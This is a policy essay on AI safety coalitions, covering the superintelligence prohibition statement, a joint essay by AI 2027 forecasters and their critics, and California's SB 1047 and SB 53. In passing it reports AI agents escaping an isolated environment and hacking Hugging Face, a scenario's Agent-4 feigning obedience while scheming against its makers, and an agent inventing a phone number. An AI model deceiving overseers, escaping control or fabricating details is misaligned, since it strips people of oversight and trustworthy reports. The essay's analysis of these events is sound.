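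Some people refused for reasons that had little to do with the text. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if not for the professional consequences, and Tegmark offered to collect pledges from people who would sign if enough colleagues did. The OpenAI employee thought this fear was unfounded at his company, because he knew of no pushback against colleagues who had backed a Californian safety bill. One supporter suspected that an email about taking the future back from "Big Tech" had put off people who work at those companies. The organisers of a separate statement for alignment researchers report in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* that some people who agreed with their view still declined to sign.

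### Two camps, and what they leave out

Tegmark used the refusals to argue that the AI safety community has split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable or would end in tyranny or extinction. He finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding safety standards like those for medicines.

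The camps don't match the three views of alignment difficulty, as one reader's restatement of the camps shows. In it, Group A works on building superintelligence safely because stopping the race seems nearly impossible, and Group B works on stopping the race because building superintelligence safely under race conditions seems nearly impossible. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard can still end up in Group A if they are even more pessimistic about politics. Someone who thinks both tasks are hopeless doesn't fit naturally in either group. A reader who held roughly that view called it "camp D", for doomer.

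Camp B has also postponed a disagreement between members who never want superintelligence and members who want it once it is safe. Several readers thought this made no difference for now, since both groups would support the same moratorium. They are probably right until the moratorium works. If scientists then announced that they could build superintelligence safely, the alliance would split over whether to lift the ban.

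Other readers objected to naming sides at all. They accepted that the disagreement was real and important, but thought the post's title invited people to pick a team instead of examining a belief. One replied to Tegmark that two incompatible strategies need not mean two groups of people. There may just be many confused humans in a complicated field who currently disagree on one policy question and could still change their minds. Another was annoyed that Tegmark had left out a common position, that people should try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

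The discussion offers some support for this objection. The reader who had restated the camps proposed a third group, for people who are uncertain and want both strategies to get enough resources. Another reader called that group fake and part of Camp A, and a long quarrel followed about how many of its members were sincere. But a few people patiently explained their side to the other. One thread cannot show which effect is larger across the field.

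### What a divisive text is good for

One reader welcomed the 2025 statement because it dissolved a conflationary alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. Similarly, one of Tegmark's main goals was to make the public aware of the two camps. By that standard, the refusals were useful. The sponsor of a moratorium learns much more from Altman's refusal to sign a call for prohibition than from his signature on the extinction statement. The sponsor also learns that Bannon and Rice might both help, and their support would matter more in Congress than another computer scientist's.

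The statement did not divide people as neatly as Tegmark's two camps suggest. People refused over the definition, secrecy, public consent or their careers, and a missing name does not show which. The signatures are ambiguous too, so a statement meant to end one conflationary alliance may have started a smaller one. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Stephen Fry, who also signed, saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Mowshowitz expected any reasonable version of the proposal to leave AI development almost untouched for some years if its critics were right that superintelligence was far off, whereas Tegmark had in mind something like a drug regulator for AI.

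A divisive text can also hurt people who never signed it. Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, but at the time he was glad it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad. He believed the letter had weakened the extinction statement that followed it, and that opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023. Even many of the signatories had not expected a pause, according to interviews by Struckman and Kupiec.

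Drafters who want to divide people on a single question should therefore ask only that question. A statement with only the safety condition would have gained at least the Californian reader's signature, and its sponsors would have learned more from the remaining refusals about who opposes a prohibition as such. The employees who signed a joint statement in July 2026 were answering a narrower question, about having the means to slow AI development.

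## An essay written jointly by forecasters of superintelligence and their critics

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), five people who disagree about how quickly AI will transform the world list forecasts and policies that they all accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect a radical transformation within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to take several decades. The essay came out in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence.

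The essay grew out of a two-day workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. There, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others. They revised it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

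The forecasters and critics wrote the text themselves, which protected them from the kind of surprise Bruce Schneier had after signing the 2023 extinction statement. They used footnotes in the Asterisk essay to mark where one side would qualify a shared claim. They also defined their most disputed term, "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning new tasks and working without supervision.

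### The two positions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its research. Its AI systems become better than any human programmer, then better than any AI researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027. Each generation is harder to supervise than the last. One of them, Agent-4, pretends to obey while it works against its makers and prepares to shape its successor.

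The scenario is more dramatic than a list of the most likely events would be. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why by imagining a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Such an event is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years, but a forecaster who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, and the resulting forecast will be too uneventful.

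Kokotajlo had made this kind of forecast before, in a 2021 post describing the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, praised the post for being mostly right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, agree that Kokotajlo was "eerily accurate" about the technology but add that he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, which he has conceded. Their own theory would predict roughly this pattern.

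They had set out the theory in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which happened to come out two weeks after the scenario. It compares AI to electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. An AI called AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because each improvement depends on data from real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

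In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman reduced their position to a prediction that there is no fast way to build an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice that people will make to keep supervising AI even when it becomes tempting to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. This is not quite the view that alignment is easy. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophe in slides for a World Bank conference: "We have work to do but we're on track."

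### What they agreed on, and each side's reasons

All five authors agree that today's AI systems are not reliably aligned, and that on the current trajectory systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. They want more research, for example on checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and on understanding how neural networks work internally. Meanwhile, they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

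Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that safeguards other than alignment will help with weaker systems, but they want alignment research mainly because they expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor find alignment helpful but expect much of the protection to come from other safeguards. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, and that better training does not supply it. Spam filters, browser protections and staff training stop the fraud instead. They expect similar defences to work against misaligned AI too.

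Several imperfect safeguards can combine into a good one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 90% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But an AI that understands its supervisors better than they understand it might defeat all three in the same way, making them little better than one. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders keep advantages, since they can examine the inside of the system and use other AIs to detect deception. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has become too capable for that kind of supervision.

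**AI must not control critical systems.** The group's examples are data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in charge over the long term. They expect a growing share of human work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

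The forecasters of superintelligence are more willing than their critics to hand over control eventually. In a footnote, they allow that it may make sense to give AIs important responsibilities once someone has rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled, though nobody is close to that. The shared commitment therefore covers only current AIs, although its heading has no such limit. The three forecasters also treat alignment as something people might one day demonstrate, which puts them closer to the moderate view than to MIRI's. This makes the essay weaker evidence of what a firmer pessimist would accept.

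The group would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate models during training and at its end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get safe harbours, guarantees that a company will not punish them for good-faith safety testing.

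Narayanan and Kapoor see better evidence as a goal in itself, because they think experts with such different worldviews are unlikely to reach a consensus. They cite social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products caused and regulators have been slow to act. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider disclosure more urgent, because if a company is automating its own research, outsiders need to know while they can still intervene. An auditor could serve both purposes, but the group did not say what should happen if the auditor and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Outside evaluators have since had to face this question in practice.

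**Government expertise.** All five want officials who can track AI, evaluate models that matter for national security and organise defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves. This suits Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred strategy, resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm from any source. Good cybersecurity protects a hospital from both human attackers and AI, but somebody has to fund it and warn the hospital when a new kind of attack appears. On the faster timeline, officials also need expertise because they may have only months to understand an acceleration inside a single company.

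**Watching for secret self-improvement.** AI companies are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect an "intelligence explosion", a series of rapid gains as each system helps build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to slow these gains. Both sides agree that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for them.

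Watching for this kind of self-improvement would also test Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, which gives them another reason to want governments to do it. They acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. But nobody in the group said what a government should do if it found this happening. Someone who expects superintelligence to follow within months would probably want to stop the work, while someone who expects other bottlenecks might only want it made public.

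### What the list leaves out

The essay does not propose a halt, a licence for training or releasing powerful models, or a cap on computing power. It also takes no position on whether companies should release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

These omissions are where the two positions conflict most directly. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had sorted resilience policies into four categories. They called three "no regret" and hoped that both camps could accept them. The fourth included open model releases, more competition and several competing regulators. They recommended pursuing these measures cautiously and admitted that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but they argue that it would concentrate power and leave many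 products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all.

For this reason they think compromise between the camps is unlikely to work. A government that licenses half the developers and lets the others release open models gets neither good containment nor healthy competition. Some policies, such as transparency, need no compromise because they help in both futures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe, so they would not supply the numbers needed for the test for support described earlier. They instead ask whether a policy would still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions were wrong. The two tests favour many of the same cheap measures.

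They also object to licences because, in their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they gave three signs that a policy is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these signs a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs.

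They object to some restrictions more than others. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale, because it could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips modest. But they think serious nonproliferation would require restricting open-weight models and even access to capable models through company servers, and that governments would have to keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. Their objection is strongest if, as they believe, rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in those months would value the delay much more.

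### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

The essay contains forecasts as well as policies. All five expected AI to "saturate" most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) within a few years, meaning that it would match or exceed expert humans on them. They were more cautious about dates, but thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Events can hardly refute a claim that something is possible, but later evidence is consistent with this one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had begun to saturate most major benchmarks. It still counted a few as unsaturated, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the joint essay had named. Developers have released stronger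 models since then, so that list may well have been out of date by December.

The group also expected AI to keep failing at ordinary tasks. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, an AI agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. But the agent lost track of login details it already had, and it invented a phone number for the review form instead of asking for the real one. A single run cannot show how often such errors happen, and this one used a model from early 2026.

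The forecast that looks weakest is that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Common Dreams reported that nobody had verified it. Even a correct proof might not refute the forecast, because a mathematician was involved and the essay does not define "independently". Still, the forecast is already in question after one year and may not hold until 2029.

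All five also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the forecasters of superintelligence agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo gave even odds that strong AGI would exist by 2030, Lifland by 2035 and Larsen by 2033. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, their dates had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed with the shared forecast when his date was 2028, and he could move his estimate earlier again.

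### Whether the policies depend on the forecasts

Most of the policies on the list would still be worth adopting if the forecasts were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended much of the list in April 2025, before the workshop. Their "no regret" policies, which they chose because they expected them to help even if their own views on AI were wrong, included transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, research on AI risks, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers. The forecasters have no reason to want less disclosure if strong AGI comes sooner than they expected.

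Both sides would want different additional measures if they expected strong AGI sooner. A law that takes three years to pass and implement is useful to someone who expects strong AGI in 2033, but much less useful to someone who expects it in 2028. The person who expects it in 2028 may also worry that a modest law could displace stronger measures. The forecasts therefore help explain why both sides could be content with a list that doesn't include a halt, but they matter less to whether each item is worthwhile.

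The group agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from the products and learn their strengths and weaknesses, and defenders can use AI against cyberattacks, though none of them wanted to push AI into everything as fast as possible. This view makes sense while AI behaves mostly as a tool, as all five expected it to before strong AGI. If strong AGI seemed close, the forecasters would have more reason to worry about how many systems already depended on AI.

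Meta's Alexandr Wang also supports the recommendation to keep people in charge. In a post declaring that "superintelligence is arriving", he wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the change will be slow, but Wang expects forthcoming models to be able to automate AI research.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned readers against combining the two positions. Their guide described each as a coherent account of what causes what, so someone who takes pieces from both may end up with contradictory beliefs. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This view was consistent with writing the joint essay because they cared more about common ground on policy than about agreement in belief.

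The warning seems too strong, though, and the same guide contains a reason to doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Thompson did almost that. He agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that attackers can use a technology to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

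People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about what AI is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but thinks the policy conclusions of those who hold it may be correct, because the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. People who want quick adoption for that reason might leave the coalition as soon as a transparency rule seemed to help China.

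By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were disappointed with how little the agreement had achieved in Washington. They said they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing and safe harbours, which both camps supported. California had already enacted a transparency law, and the federal draft with licensed auditors appeared a month later. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted the difficulty before the joint essay came out. They had written that if governments could not pass even the measures both sides agreed on, there was little hope for the much more radical ones that people worried about imminent superintelligence wanted.

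The group had also promised to keep working on metrics that would show which of the two futures was arriving. The closest published project is CRUX, through which Kapoor and colleagues ran the App Store experiment. Narayanan is one of its authors, and its members have a range of expectations about AI. They thank Kokotajlo for conversations and Carlini for advice on the experiment, but CRUX is not the joint work the essay described, because none of the three forecasters is an author.

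Any such metric faces a difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor have pointed out. Their theory concerns how slowly AI changes society, so a new model's performance, whether record-breaking or disappointing, is not evidence for or against it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, by contrast, treat some tests of AI research ability as important evidence of how soon AI will automate that research. The two sides might do better to measure how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it. CRUX listed the automation of AI research among the subjects it planned to test.

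## California's two AI safety bills: one vetoed, one signed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the second, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but largely lets them decide what the plans contain.

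Wiener wrote both bills, on the same subject and under the same governor, but the second asked for less. Together they come close to a natural experiment on how much a coalition grows when it reduces its demands. Support in the legislature hardly grew. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a wiki article on SB 1047, gives votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives SB 53's final Senate vote as 29 to 8, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favour in what appears to be the Assembly. SB 53 therefore gained perhaps eleven votes in the Assembly and none in the Senate, but the governor signed it. The comparison is rough because an election, an expert report and a year of progress in AI came between the bills.

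### What the bills required

The comparison below uses the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Both bills identify frontier models by the number of calculations used to train them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or heavily retrain such a model | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
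| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None, but large developers must follow their own published plan |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions, plus a yearly outside audit from 2026 | Yes, with redactions, plus a report with each new model |
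| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

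The two bills addressed similar harms. SB 1047 covered mass casualties from weapons that a model helped create, and cyberattacks and other serious crimes that caused at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and it explicitly includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control.

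People's views of alignment would have most affected how they interpreted SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would expect a competent company to meet the duty with good testing. Someone who thinks it is nearly impossible would say that no amount of care makes it reasonable to release a superintelligent model. A court that agreed would have had to treat the bill as a ban on releasing such a model, though a company that took the required precautions could still have trained and evaluated one.

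SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to stop other people's altered copies of their open-weight models from causing critical harm, unless the alteration involved a very large amount of further training. The shutdown requirement did not cover downloaded copies, because it applied only to copies the developer controlled. But a company has little power over what strangers do with a model it gives away, so the safest way to comply might have been to stop releasing open-weight models.

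The maximum penalty for a first violation that causes harm would have been at least ten times higher under SB 1047 than it is under SB 53. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $200 million on computing power to train a model could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, before any damages. Under SB 53, a company can owe at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty.

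SB 53 has one provision with some force, which makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published safety plan, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable. But the developer writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the supporters and opponents of SB 1047 argued about

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported SB 1047 in a letter quoted in *AI policy should prioritize visibility into trajectories*, an essay on what divided the two sides. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and were worried about the next generation of AI if companies developed it without enough care and oversight. Their argument reflects the moderate view because it assumes that care would help. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. After the veto, its policy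 counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in a California Senate press release that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might materialise quickly.

Most opponents gave reasons that had little to do with alignment. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator said it would burden young companies and open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that developers would stop sharing models that universities and small firms depend on. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as they do with electric motors.

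LeCun, then at Meta, was the clearest exception. He also defended open models, but he rejected the premise that AI systems were anywhere near posing an existential threat, so he saw drawbacks in the bill and almost no benefit. Anthropic supported the bill, though without enthusiasm. After asking for amendments and getting some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

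Judging by the reasons people gave, then, it was mainly those at the two ends of the debate who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, while the companies and investors in between argued about cost, open models and jurisdiction. These arguments overlap. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will accept a loss of open models that seems intolerable at 1%, so some of the opponents who talked about cost may have been assuming the danger was low without saying so. Companies also had an obvious financial interest in the outcome. The essay that quotes the Bengio and Hinton letter acknowledges that it is tempting to explain everyone's position by self-interest, but argues that self-interest was not the whole explanation.

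### The veto message and what followed

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

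In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the last point. He argued that if a company has built a dangerous general system, telling people which uses are allowed does little good, because nobody can enforce the rule on the users, let alone on the system itself. His objection is strong for a model that might act against its users' wishes, but weaker for ordinary harms such as biased hiring software, where the user is a company that a regulator can fine.

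Newsom's veto message does little to explain why he signed the next bill, SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of where a model is used. It narrows most duties further, to companies with large revenues. The legislature even conceded in the bill's findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later and that another law might then be necessary. If Newsom's objection to targeting large models had been decisive in 2024, it should have counted against SB 53 as well.

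Between the two bills, people who had disagreed about SB 1047 began looking for something they could all support. Two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, had criticised the bill. Kokotajlo, who was much more worried about where AI was heading, had defended it. They wrote that they still disagreed about its merits but had found wide agreement in private about the state of AI.

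They agreed most of all that the public knew too little. The leading companies had largely stopped publishing their most advanced research, so a misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. They also thought it possible that a company could build a system of world-changing ability almost entirely in secret. Both of them could therefore support four measures:

- A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and a government institute could withhold the company's name.
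- Companies would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from faults.
- Companies would publish safety cases, which are arguments for why a model will pursue its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Outside scientists could criticise these arguments, but no regulator would have to approve them.
- Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection, with SB 1047's final text as the starting point.

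Newsom, meanwhile, had convened a group of experts that Li helped lead. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Because Li had opposed SB 1047, other opponents could hardly dismiss the report as the work of the bill's supporters. Wiener said the recommendations had shaped his new bill, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch article. SB 53's opening findings credit the group with "sound principles" and name whistleblower protection, public information and incident reporting as ways to make the industry more transparent.

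In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. SB 53 partly took this approach. According to Liberal.gr, which cites Politico, a late amendment limited the detailed reports to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and asked smaller frontier developers only for general information.

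### Why the second bill succeeded

One explanation is that transparency is worthwhile however serious the risks turn out to be. Ball and Kokotajlo said it had less downside than other regulations and was more likely to win wide support. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* made the same case to people who doubt the danger. It acknowledged that views differ on whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and argued that published safety plans and test results would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further rules were needed. On this account, sceptics expected the information to be reassuring and pessimists expected it to be alarming, so both wanted it.

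The other explanation is that SB 53 required so little that nobody with money at stake had much reason to fight it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

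The companies' behavior fits the second explanation better. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not. In a letter to Newsom shortly before the final vote, OpenAI avoided naming the bill and asked that companies meeting federal or European standards count as having met California's, to prevent duplication. Andreessen Horowitz still argued that state AI laws could unconstitutionally burden trade between states. Both now had less to lose if the bill passed, and their remaining objections were mostly about jurisdiction, but neither had come to see the bill as valuable.

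The differences between SB 53 and the Ball and Kokotajlo proposal are also evidence against the idea that the outcome depended on what experts on both sides valued. SB 53 does not make companies announce a new capability when they first observe it. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They don't have to publish the goals they train a model to follow, and they publish summaries of risk assessments where Ball and Kokotajlo wanted a full argument for safety. The special whistleblower protections also cover fewer people than SB 1047's would have. Ball, a critic of SB 1047, and Kokotajlo, a pessimist about alignment, had agreed on a more demanding transparency rule than California adopted. This suggests that the law was limited to what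 companies would tolerate, although perhaps nobody in Sacramento pushed hard for the missing measures.

The two explanations are compatible, because a low cost is part of what makes a policy no-regret, but they lead to different advice. If transparency won because both sides valued the information, campaigners could ask for more of it and keep most of their supporters. If it won because it was cheap, each addition that costs companies money or exposes their secrets will bring back some of the old opposition. The record from 2024 and 2025 better supports the second explanation, at least for companies and investors. The first seems closer to the truth for researchers and policy writers, who had no compliance costs.

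### Whether publication helps against a dangerous model

People who think alignment is very hard complain that publishing a danger, as SB 53 requires, does not remove it. A company could find that its new model posed a grave risk, summarise this finding in its report and release the model on the same day. It would break the law only if it misled the public, failed to report or violated its own safety plan. The legislature partly acknowledged this problem in the bill's findings, which say that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But SB 53 does not make such care a legal duty, as SB 1047 would have done.

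The complaint is stronger on short timelines. If a company took three months to turn a worrying internal model into an uncontrollable one, a quarterly summary might reach the state too late. Even if officials read it in time, SB 53 would give them no power to make the company stop.

Supporters of transparency reply that stronger rules need evidence and a legal structure that did not exist before. A legislator setting a safety standard in 2028 will have several years of safety plans to compare, a definition of a frontier developer that the state reviews every year, and an office that already receives incident reports. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* names Bengio, Kokotajlo and Ball among those asking for more transparency. For people who expect fast progress, it adds that transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately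 if capabilities advance faster than safeguards.

This reply works well for someone with a moderate view, who expects there to be time to use the evidence. It is much weaker for someone who expects the first uncontrollable system to leave no chance to correct the mistake. They can still support SB 53 as better than nothing, unless they fear that it will exhaust public support for stronger laws. That has not happened in the states so far. The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked for further measures in September 2026, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

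OpenAI's request came in August 2026, a few weeks after AI agents it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI called SB 53 an important foundation and wanted it to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach a third party's security. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. It had fought SB 1047 and was now proposing to add to that bill's successor, as supporters of gradual lawmaking would hope. But the hack had given OpenAI a strong reason to look responsible, and it is hard to say whether it would have made the request otherwise.

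### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can read the safety plans and model reports that companies publish under SB 53, but much of what companies file with the state is secret. The law exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed and figures combined, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. In December 2026, the public could not tell how many incident reports the state had received, if any. No penalty under the law appears to have become public by then.

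SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and Wiener called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

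SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included any case where a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If OpenAI's models were large enough to fall under the bill, the company would probably have had to report the hack within 72 hours, though its lawyers could have disputed whether the hack demonstrably increased that risk. A coalition can therefore lose a lot in a bill's definitions, which few voters or journalists read.

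California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The suit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards that followed the hack.

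Bonta is asking a court to apply general law to the building and testing of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which is roughly the failure that SB 1047's duty of care addressed. This counts against the claim that transparency laws supply the legal basis for stronger action, since the basis in this case is general law. A year after the state passed a transparency law, Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times for *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem was still unknown.

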